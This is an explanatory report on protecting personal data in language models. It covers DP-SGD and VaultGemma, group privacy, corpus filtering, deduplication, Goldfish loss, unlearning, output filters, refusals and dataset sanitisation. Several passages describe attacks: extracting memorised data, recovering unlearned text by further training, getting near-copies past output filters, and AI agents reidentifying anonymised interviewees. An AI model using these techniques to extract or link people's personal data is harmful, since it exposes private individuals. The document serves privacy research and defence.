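If the secret is ten random digits, κ is one in ten billion, and a budget of ε = 2 raises the limit to less than one in a billion. If the secret is which of ten local employers someone works for, κ is 10%, and the same budget raises the limit to 74%. Differential privacy therefore protects a phone number much better than a fact an attacker could nearly guess.

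No later computation on a differentially private model can weaken its privacy guarantee unless that computation uses the training data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this property as post-processing invariance. The guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker queries the model for years or studies its weights.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually obtain this guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Standard training calculates a gradient for each text in a batch, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. It then averages these gradients and uses the average to adjust the weights. One unusual text can have a large effect on that average.

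DP-SGD begins by drawing the batch at random, with the same small chance for every text. It then calculates a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each text and clips it, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit *C*:

clipped *g*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / max(1, |*g*ᵢ| / *C*)

If the clipping threshold *C* is 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 8 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. A page with an unfamiliar phone number may produce a long gradient because the model predicts the digits badly, and clipping caps the page's influence.

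Next, DP-SGD adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size *B*:

noisy gradient = (1/*B*) × (Σ clipped *g*ᵢ + σ*C* × *z*)

Here *z* is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Adding or removing one text changes the sum by at most *C*, and noise on a similar scale makes that change hard to detect. The software then updates the weights with the noisy gradient and draws a new batch.

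Each update uses up some of the privacy budget, so the developer has to calculate the total, which is called privacy accounting. Suppose that each of 100,000 updates had an ε of 0.001. Adding them gives ε = 100, which is almost no protection. But the leaks from different updates are random and partly cancel out, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. A standard theorem gives a total ε of about 2.2 in this example, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Modern accounting software calculates lower totals for DP-SGD, partly because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given text.

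### Why batches have to be so large

DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, and the amount doesn't depend on how many texts the batch contains. In a bigger batch, the gradients add up wherever the texts have something in common, such as grammar, so the noise is smaller relative to their sum. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures noise by the noise-batch ratio, σ/*B*.

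In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a differentially private model with a billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives σ = 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. After division by the batch size, the noise across all billion weights has a total length of about 0.04 × *C*. With a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 × *C*, while the average clipped gradient is at most *C* long. A model can still learn something when noise dominates each update, because the noise averages out over many updates, but it learns slowly.

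Large batches need a lot of computation for each update. They also include each text more often, which uses up more of the privacy budget. This is why McKenna and colleagues found diminishing returns from increasing the batch size alone. The noise-batch ratio kept falling steadily only when the privacy budget or the amount of data also grew.

The noise added for differential privacy interferes more with training in wider models. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, explain that the useful part of a gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them. If a model's layers become four times as wide and nothing else changes, the useful part makes up roughly half as large a share of each update.

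### Scaling laws for private training

Scaling laws predict how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. For ordinary models, a well-known rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. To find the equivalent for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used privacy accounting to work out which combinations of privacy budget, batch size and amount of data would produce each noise level.

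The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best size was about 100 million parameters with differential privacy and about 10 billion without it. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was usually 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter. Configuring private training by the rule for non-private training took 5 to 100 times as much computation as the best configuration to reach the same result.

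With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, more computing power also stopped reducing the loss beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10.

These results come from models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides, not from chatbots that predict the next word. The researchers also used one physical batch size and calculated the effect of larger ones. VaultGemma was a good test of the approach because its developers used a refined version of these laws to choose its configuration. Its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

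### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as its Gemma 2 models, using 2,048 specialised chips. Training took 100,000 updates, each on about half a million sequences of 1,024 tokens. The total was about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

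VaultGemma's privacy budget is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with those of the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
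| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is proportionally widest in general knowledge, where many answers depend on facts that few texts mention. Part of the gap is due to Gemma 3's newer design and different training data. But VaultGemma performs only about as well as GPT-2 despite far more training, so private training evidently reduces ability a great deal.

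The developers tested for discoverable memorisation by prompting each model with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50 tokens. They counted both exact matches and near matches, which differed by up to 10%. They detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model they tested, but not in VaultGemma.

With no matches in a million random samples, the true rate is probably below about three in a million. Tens of thousands of the dataset's roughly 13 billion sequences could still be memorised, so the test can't show that VaultGemma has memorised nothing. It also doesn't separate the effect of privacy from that of a weaker model, which might memorise less anyway. The test is still useful alongside the formal guarantee because it uses real text, including passages that recur in the corpus, for which the guarantee is much weaker.

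VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model released after fully private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions models with several billion parameters, but only for private fine-tuning. In an October 2026 paper on making larger private models easier to train, Wang, Bu and Zhang test no model larger than GPT-2.

### From one sequence to one person

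A privacy budget means little without its privacy unit. VaultGemma's guarantee compares a model trained with a particular sequence to one trained without it, but removing a person's data from a corpus usually means removing many sequences. If someone's data appears in *k* sequences, the general rule for group privacy gives a weaker guarantee:

ε becomes *k*ε

δ becomes δ × *k* × exp((*k* − 1)ε)

If ten of VaultGemma's training sequences contain emails from the same office worker, the worker's ε is 10 × 2 = 20, and δ becomes 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10 × exp(18), or about 0.07. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens. Its last column gives the highest share of members that a test could correctly identify while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

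| Sequences with the person's data | ε | exp(ε) | δ | Highest possible share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 55% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.07 | practically 100% |

*Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives a tighter version of the rule, which lowers the last δ to about 0.008. That makes no practical difference, because an ε of 20 already allows an attacker to be almost certain that the worker's emails were in the data.

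At 12 sequences, the δ from the general rule exceeds 1, so the guarantee excludes nothing. Twelve full sequences hold about 9,000 words. The Reddit users in the AutoProfiler study had each written about 36,000 words, in hundreds of separate comments that could end up in hundreds of sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore puts almost no limit on what a model could learn from such a writer's work as a whole, including the habits and interests that let a model recognise an unsigned text.

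Even a person with a single web page may have more than one sequence in the training data. VaultGemma's developers sampled documents from their better sources up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy as a separate unit. For a page with seven copies, ε is 14. Copies on other websites also count separately, unless the developer removes duplicates first.

These figures are upper limits on leakage, and the actual leakage may be far lower. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that researchers have derived tighter group limits specifically for DP-SGD. The weak guarantee for a prolific writer doesn't mean that an attacker could recover the writer's data.

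### Making the person the unit

The obvious remedy is to make the privacy unit a person instead of a sequence. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) argues for this because someone may type a sensitive phrase several times and should still be protected.

Chua and colleagues compared two ways to protect all of a person's texts together. The simpler one keeps at most *k* texts from each person and adds enough noise to protect them as a group. The other changes DP-SGD to sample people at random instead of texts. It averages the gradients from several of each sampled person's texts and clips the average, so nobody can change the sum by more than *C*, however much they have written.

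They tested both on a small GPT-2 model and the Enron emails, treating each sender as one unit. The average sender had 13 emails in the training data, the median sender had 2, and one had 5,049. A guarantee for single emails would therefore have protected senders very unequally. Without differential privacy, the model's perplexity was about 20. With person-level privacy, it was between 28 and 30 in the better settings at ε = 8, and about 34 or 35 at ε = 1.

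Companies that hold their users' data can use such a guarantee. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) mentions that Google had announced the first launch of a language model trained on user data with a formal person-level guarantee. Google stated the privacy budget in a different unit, which corresponds to an ε of at most about 9.4 for δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

### Text without a clear owner

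Developers cannot sort web text by person the way a company can group emails by sender. A forum thread contains the words of several people, who often quote each other. A newspaper story about a divorce contains facts about two people, and perhaps their children, but the byline is the journalist's. One person's posts may be spread over five usernames, and the developer would have to reidentify that person to group the posts into one privacy unit.

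Even perfect grouping by author would cover only what people wrote themselves, not what employers, clubs and relatives publish about them. Covering those texts too would require each person's unit to include every text that mentions them. Those texts also mention other people, so the units would overlap, and removing one person's unit would remove part of many other people's units.

In *VaultGemma*, their announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call the sequence a natural unit for their mix of data but acknowledge that person-level privacy would be better where data maps clearly to users. They explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. This is useful for general knowledge, such as the capital of France, but it also means the model may reveal a home address that a dozen directories have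 copied.

Differential privacy also deliberately covers only the added risk of being in the data, because, as Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy*, no useful database can guarantee that people will learn nothing about an individual from it, even an individual who isn't in it. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a model trained with differential privacy can learn from thousands of other people's posts that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne, then use this to work out where a stranger who mentions one lives.

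### Private fine-tuning after public pretraining

Another response is to pretrain on the web without differential privacy and use it only when fine-tuning on clearly private data. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls, 2020) gives the example of transcribed conversations between doctors and patients. The model has already learned the language from the web, so it has less to learn from the noisy updates. The participants are also known, so developers can choose a sensible privacy unit. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same approach to a model that completes a company's code.

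Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*) measured how well differential privacy protects repeated personal data. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on data in which each email address and phone number appeared between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it produced the right one. Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B revealed 88% of the items that had appeared ten times, and Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64%.

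With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded, even for items with 50 copies. For those items, the general group rule gives an ε of 250, which is too weak to rule out extraction. The noise apparently protected repeated data much better than the worst-case calculation guarantees, at least against this attack. Clipping without noise was unreliable. At ten copies, it cut Gemma 2's extraction rate from 88% to 41%, but at 50 copies, Gemma 3 1B's rate was higher with clipping (83%) than without (62%).

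The models also became worse at their tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2 scored 74% with DP-SGD and 87% without it, while Llama scored 47% and 79%. The batches contained only 64 examples, far fewer than private training needs. Larger batches might have reduced the loss of accuracy, but they might also have let the models learn more personal data. After private fine-tuning, VaultGemma had learned so little that it did no better than guessing on the same test, so it had little personal data to leak.

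Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, and it revealed 46% of the items with 50 copies, so private pretraining does not protect data that a developer adds later. The *VaultGemma* report argues that private fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining can also create a false sense of security, because it doesn't erase personal data that the model has already memorised from the web. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes privately can protect its patients' records, but not someone whose phone number was in the pretraining data.

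### Privacy and hallucination

DP-SGD treats a fact that appears in only one sequence the same way whether it is a stranger's phone number or the discovery date of an obscure mineral, so a private model should know fewer rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models also state more falsehoods. The researchers gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. An automated tool then split the results into claims and checked them against the real articles. The table shows the average share of claims that the articles supported.

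| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | VaultGemma | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 on AI | 51.9% | 49.4% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| 231 on science | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| 250 chosen at random | 26.6% | 28.7% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did worse than the ordinary Gemma models on all three sets. On science it did no better than GPT-2, even though it had probably trained on those Wikipedia articles, which were written after GPT-2's training. Neither Gemma model is a perfect comparison, because Gemma 2 2B had the same training data as VaultGemma but is about twice as large, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size but newer. The two scored similarly, though, so size or age is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

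Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on articles it had not seen. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were right after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so the model fine-tuned at ε = 8 seems to have gained nothing from the new articles. Human annotators who checked 30 of the topics found a larger difference. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

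The researchers suggest that noise flattens the model's predictions. An ordinary model that has learned a date gives most of the probability to the right one, while a private model spreads it over several plausible dates. The private model still has to write one of them, so it produces a wrong date instead of leaving the date out. However, private fine-tuning had no significant effect on facts learned in the earlier, non-private pretraining.

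In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even with 60. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency and used a tiny dataset, which makes private training much harder. VaultGemma, trained at ε = 2, answers some trivia questions correctly, so these thresholds don't carry over to a large corpus. But a developer who chooses a stricter budget to protect people will probably still get a model that learns fewer facts and produces more false statements.

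### What an agent can still find

A privacy guarantee from training applies to the model's weights and doesn't limit what an agent finds on the web. Even if VaultGemma's weights held no trace of a woman's phone number, an agent built on the model could still look the number up in an online directory and report it. To prevent that, someone would have to take the page down, block access to it or make the agent refuse.

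## Filtering, deduplication, unlearning and refusals

Developers have less demanding defences than differential privacy, but none has a mathematical guarantee, so only tests can show how well they work. Some are applied to the corpus before training, some to the model, and some to a dataset before publication. Like differential privacy, defences that change the corpus or the weights do little against matching and web investigation, because these use text from outside the model.

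### Filtering the corpus

The simplest filter searches for patterns, such as ten digits grouped like a US phone number. Developers then typically delete each match, replace it with a tag or hide part of it, as *Common Corpus* (2025) describes.

Pattern matching is fast but makes many mistakes. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, added rules to an existing set of patterns, such as a check for valid area codes, and inspected samples of the matches in the Pile. Only about 30% of the strings flagged as phone numbers were real. One false match was 2147483647, the upper limit for whole numbers in many programs, which starts with a Dallas area code. With the older patterns, almost none of the flagged strings were real, although Elazar and colleagues had measured 65% precision on the same corpus. The newer sample drew on every kind of text in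 the Pile, including academic papers full of other long numbers, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure measures how many real phone numbers the patterns missed.

Names have no fixed pattern. In a small test on résumés, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that pattern matching alone caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every name not known in advance. Tools that added a trained classifier caught all the personal data, though results are worse on harder texts. A detector tested in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) made no errors on email addresses, but its precision and recall for locations were between 52% and 62%. It caught every personal date, but only 13% of the dates it masked were personal.

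OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small language model converted into a classifier. It looks at the words on both sides of each token and assigns the token to one of eight kinds of personal data or to none. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report these error rates:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark of artificial text | 94% | 98% |
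| Artificial medical and legal questions | 41% | 80% |
| Single items with a clue before them, such as "my home number is" | 95% | 86% |
| Single items without a clue | 82% | 58% |

The 41% figure somewhat understates the filter's performance, because that dataset counts only the writer's own details as personal. The drop in recall without contextual clues is more worrying. Recall for phone numbers fell from 92% to 32%, and many phone numbers on the web appear in lists without surrounding text.

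Classifiers may now be fast enough to run over a whole training corpus, although Subramani and colleagues considered them too slow. The Privacy Filter uses 50 million parameters per token, so by the usual rules of thumb, running it over a corpus would take about 0.2% of the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on that corpus.

An imperfect filter can still be useful, because memorisation depends heavily on repetition. If a filter removes 490 of the 500 copies of someone's contact details, a model is much less likely to memorise them. But filtering errors are often systematic, so a filter that doesn't recognise the format of those details may miss all 500 copies.

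Removing one person's data from training can also change whether a model memorises someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that adding personal data to training could make a model memorise up to 7.5 times as much of the other personal data. This suggests that filtering also protects some of the items it misses. But they also found that removing some items could cause the model to memorise others it had not memorised before.

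Filtering mainly limits extraction. The rest of each page stays in the corpus, so membership inference can still work on it, and a model can still learn how its author writes.

### Exact and approximate deduplication

Exact deduplication removes repeated documents, or repeated passages above a certain length. Approximate deduplication also removes documents that are merely similar. It usually breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences and compares the two sets, A and B:

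similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Deduplication software estimates how similar two documents are from short numerical summaries, because a web corpus contains too many pairs to compare in full. If two documents score above a threshold, often 0.8, the software keeps only one.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained after deduplication output memorised text about a tenth as often and were at least as accurate. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel explained the large reduction in memorised output in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), showing that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one.

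Deduplication can easily miss contact details. Suppose two 600-word company announcements each include the same 60-word contact block but otherwise share no text. Each page has 596 five-word sequences, and 56 of them appear on both. The pages have 1,136 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 56 / 1,136, or about 5%, which is too low for approximate deduplication to remove either page. A search for repeated passages with the 50-token minimum used by Lee and colleagues would find the block, but it would miss a name and phone number repeated on their own.

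A lower minimum would catch more contact details, but it would also delete common phrases. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *RAT-Bench* that aggressive deduplication of passages can make a model less useful. Deduplication also does not prevent authorship attribution, because a prolific writer's posts are all different. It weakens membership inference only for texts that had copies.

### The Goldfish loss

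Developers can also change the training procedure. Hans, Wen and colleagues proposed the Goldfish loss in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). It leaves out about one token in every *k* when it calculates the loss:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for *i* in G

where G is the set of tokens that count. The model reads the skipped tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original. The gaps must be in the same places whenever the passage recurs, or the model would learn the missing tokens from another copy. The software therefore chooses them by a fixed calculation on the few tokens before each one.

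In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with *k* = 4.

Apertus, a family of open models that Swiss universities released in 2025, was trained with the method on a full corpus with *k* = 50, which skips 2% of tokens. Its developers planted passages from books in the corpus up to 128 times, and the models reproduced them about as poorly as text that was not in their training data.

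Short personal details are harder to protect than book passages. If a phone number takes ten tokens, the chance that Apertus's training skipped none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Because Apertus chooses which tokens to skip from the 50 preceding tokens, a short contact line that follows different text on every page has different gaps on every page, so training includes digits on one page that it skipped on another. A smaller *k* would make training more likely to skip part of the number, but also less efficient.

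The tokens that do count still become more probable, so membership tests can use them. The model also learns a writer's habits and interests from them.

### Deleted pages and unlearning

People who find their details in a model's answer may delete the page the details came from. As the GPT-2 study showed, this does not remove the text from a model already trained on it. Training used a copy of the page to make tiny adjustments to the model's weights, mixed with adjustments from billions of other texts, and deleting the original page does not reverse them. Deletion can only keep the text out of future crawls and away from agents that browse the web, and only if no other site has a copy.

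The certain remedy is to train the model again without the page, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. A common approach trains it to predict the unwanted text badly while it keeps predicting other text well:

minimise: loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the model should forget.

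A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked about the others. The two groups of facts were independent, so retraining could not have taught the model the answers. The model still recovered 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining, so the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

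Unlearned text can also return word for word. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues made models unlearn passages from *Harry Potter*, then trained them on general information about the series, and the models began to output the passages again. Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect without unlearning. Personal data that a model had been trained on but had not memorised became memorised after further training on similar-looking data. This accounted for up to a third of the memorised items in their settings.

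Unlearning offers little protection in an open model, because anyone can train the model further. It is more useful in a commercial model that outsiders can only query, though the developer would have to retest the model after each update. Someone also has to specify what the model should forget, which is feasible for a phone number but not for the hundreds of posts from which a model has learned to recognise someone's writing.

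### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's text before the user sees it. To prevent copying, it compares each run of, for example, ten tokens with an index of the training corpus and makes the model choose another word when it finds a match. This blocks every exact copy, which is stronger than anything unlearning achieves, but a copy with one word changed in every ten contains no matching run and passes the filter. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports such near-copies in the output of filtered models and shows that users could deliberately obtain them.

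Personal details need even less rewording to get past a filter that blocks long verbatim matches with training data. A model can put a memorised phone number in a new sentence or write it with different spacing, and the filter will miss it. A filter that looks for any phone number would catch more of these, but it can't easily tell a private number from a restaurant's.

The index is a risk because it contains the training text. A user who can see that the filter has blocked a sentence learns that the sentence was in the corpus, so a defence against extraction can make membership inference easier. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter could reveal secret keys that the model had not memorised.

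Filters of this kind don't affect the other three routes, where the answer is a name or a profile that the model puts together in its own words.

### Refusals and their cost

Refusals could in principle block every route except membership inference, which can work from the model's probabilities without asking it for anything sensitive. But models refuse inconsistently. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess the traits of invented people. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) asked three models, including the later GPT-5.1, to name real people from edited interviews, and saw no refusals in 2,862 attempts. Models also rarely refuse to name the author of a text, and Desai and colleagues call the available defences limited.

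Refusals hinder research, because the people who measure these risks make the same requests as attackers. Krčo and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 as their attacker instead of GPT-5, so their results may understate what a stronger model could infer. Telling a model not to link records can also make it worse at ordinary analysis, as Ko and colleagues found with Claude 4.5. The effect on GPT-5 was much smaller. When the user named a target, the instruction cut GPT-5's rate of linking from 85% to 2%, while its score for completing the task fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. At least on simple tables, then, a model can be told not to link records without becoming much worse at analysis.

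### Sanitising a dataset before release

Researchers and companies publish interviews and chat logs, usually after software has masked names and other identifiers. They need to know whether someone could still identify the people in the text.

Krčo and colleagues tested 12 text-sanitising tools on artificial texts about 100 invented people, whose traits they drew from US census data. GPT-4.1 then guessed the traits from the sanitised text. A person counted as reidentified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or if the other traits gave roughly a one-in-five chance or better of picking out the right American.

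| How the text gave the facts | Reidentified before | Reidentified after, average of 12 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 100% | 44% |
| In unusual forms, such as slang or odd formatting | 98% | 69% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% |

A more elaborate method rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer certain facts from it. With a complete list of the facts to hide, it reduced the rate at which the model could infer plainly stated facts to 2%. With a generic list the rate was 56%, worse than with most of the simpler tools. People who publish real interviews rarely know which facts they need to hide.

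These tests involved no web search. Wen and Li, both at Northeastern University, added web search in their study of 822 simulated interviews. The interviews were based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity and linked to pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty people compared samples with real interviews and could not tell which were simulated. Because the researchers knew who each interview was about, they could check every identification, which nobody could do with the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts.

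The study tested 15 model set-ups, most with web search but without access to the original Reddit posts. The five best named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three open models could also do so in 15% to 28% of interviews without any search, using what they had learned in training. For the two strongest of these, blocking all the online evidence would have prevented only about half of the successful identifications. Taking pages down would therefore have protected only some of these people.

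Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, so the rates start much higher. The table gives the average for 12 set-ups and the result for Kimi K3, one of the strongest.

| Defence | Average share named | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% |
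| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the agent to protect privacy | 21.6% | 7.0% |

After masking, at least one set-up could still name 85.3% of the people. A job, a project and a time span can identify someone even without a name. False details worked better than masking, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the interview less useful as evidence.

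The privacy instruction has the lowest average, but it protects a published dataset only if whoever downloads the data chooses to use the instruction. The instruction also barely affected some models. Of the answers that withheld the name, 37% came from agents that had already found it while searching, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details.

The people in this study had all put their identity and work online, so the rates do not apply to interviewees in general. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 real Anthropic transcripts and found 43 matches they considered verified, or 3.4%. That search used a smaller model and could count only people who had left public evidence of their identity, so the true figure may be higher.

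In the companion study, Li and colleagues tried to protect 53 real transcripts from that collection that an agent had linked to a person. Their system, AURA, uses an agent to find the details that identify the person, masks those passages, writes several vaguer replacements and picks the version that reveals least. The table shows how many of the 53 people three attacking models could still identify, and how much of the content useful to researchers remained.

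| Method | People still identified | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Microsoft's Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA (best version for content) | 2–7 | 76.1% |
| Differentially private word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

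AURA offers the best compromise here, although seven out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 25%. The reference identities are also the researchers' own judgments. A publisher can't withdraw a dataset that others have downloaded, so a version that defeats today's agents will also have to withstand later ones.

Sanitising may work better for texts whose details are not also public. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, describes a test of 15 detectors on medical texts and concludes that pseudonymising such texts has become "very safe" with a large enough combination of detectors. A patient's blood values and medication seldom appear online, so an agent probably has little to search for once the name is removed. It would have more to search for if a film critic talked about work, because the critic has already published most of the clues.

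## How laboratories and regulators test for these risks

Laboratories publish their model tests in a technical report or in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. The published tests most relevant to personal data measure how much training text a model recites and whether it refuses to help track or watch people. European regulators ask more broadly whether anyone could reasonably get personal data out of the model.

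### The Gemma memorisation rate

Google reports a memorisation rate for its Gemma models, based on the 50-token prefix test that its researchers also ran on VaultGemma:

memorisation rate = continuations that match the training text / all continuations

*VaultGemma* uses the protocol from the Gemma 3 report. The testers sample evenly across the training data sources. They count exact matches, and they also count a continuation as approximately memorised if its edit distance from the original (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other) is at most 10%, or about five tokens. The memorisation rate has fallen with each generation of ordinary Gemma models, which the VaultGemma team attributes to changes in the models' design and training.

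Because the protocol samples every source equally, its result can differ from the share of the whole corpus that a model has memorised. Suppose a corpus is 90% web pages and 10% computer code, and a model memorises 0.01% of the web passages and 0.2% of the code. The model has memorised 0.029% of the corpus, but a test that samples both sources equally gives 0.105%. The protocol is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a corpus a model has memorised.

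The test for approximate memorisation is also poorly suited to short personal details. Gemma's software splits numbers into single digits, so a continuation could get half of a ten-digit phone number wrong and still count as approximately memorised. More seriously, if a model gives the right phone number but then diverges from the rest of the passage, the test counts this as no memorisation even though the number has been revealed.

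Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 adds a check for personal data. Google ran the memorised outputs through a Google Cloud tool that flags possible personal information, and it found none for any Gemma 3 model. The tool is designed to flag too much rather than too little, which makes the result more reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of memorised outputs. If there were 300, for example, finding no personal data would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 1%. Even that would be a clear improvement on GPT-2, where about 2.6% of memorised examples contained a private person's contact details. The VaultGemma report describes no such check, though it says Google filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data.

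Outsiders can download Gemma's weights but not its training corpus, so they cannot rerun the test. Models with a published corpus are easier to check. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, tested whether it would recite book passages they had planted in its training data. Outside researchers ran their own extraction tests on OLMo 2 without needing its developer's help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, but none of its headings concerns memorisation. It describes the training data in general terms, saying that the company's crawler follows website owners' instructions about what it may visit and skips pages that require a login, and that the company cleaned the data with methods that include deduplication and classification. This description doesn't show what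 training data the model can reproduce. The successor, version 5.2, has its own card, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in its summary of the training.

### Refusing to identify or track people

The clearest published test of whether a model refuses to identify people dates from 2023 and concerns faces. In its system card for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. That rate is weak evidence of how models handle text. In the authorship experiments, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 declined to name a text's writer in fewer than 2% of cases.

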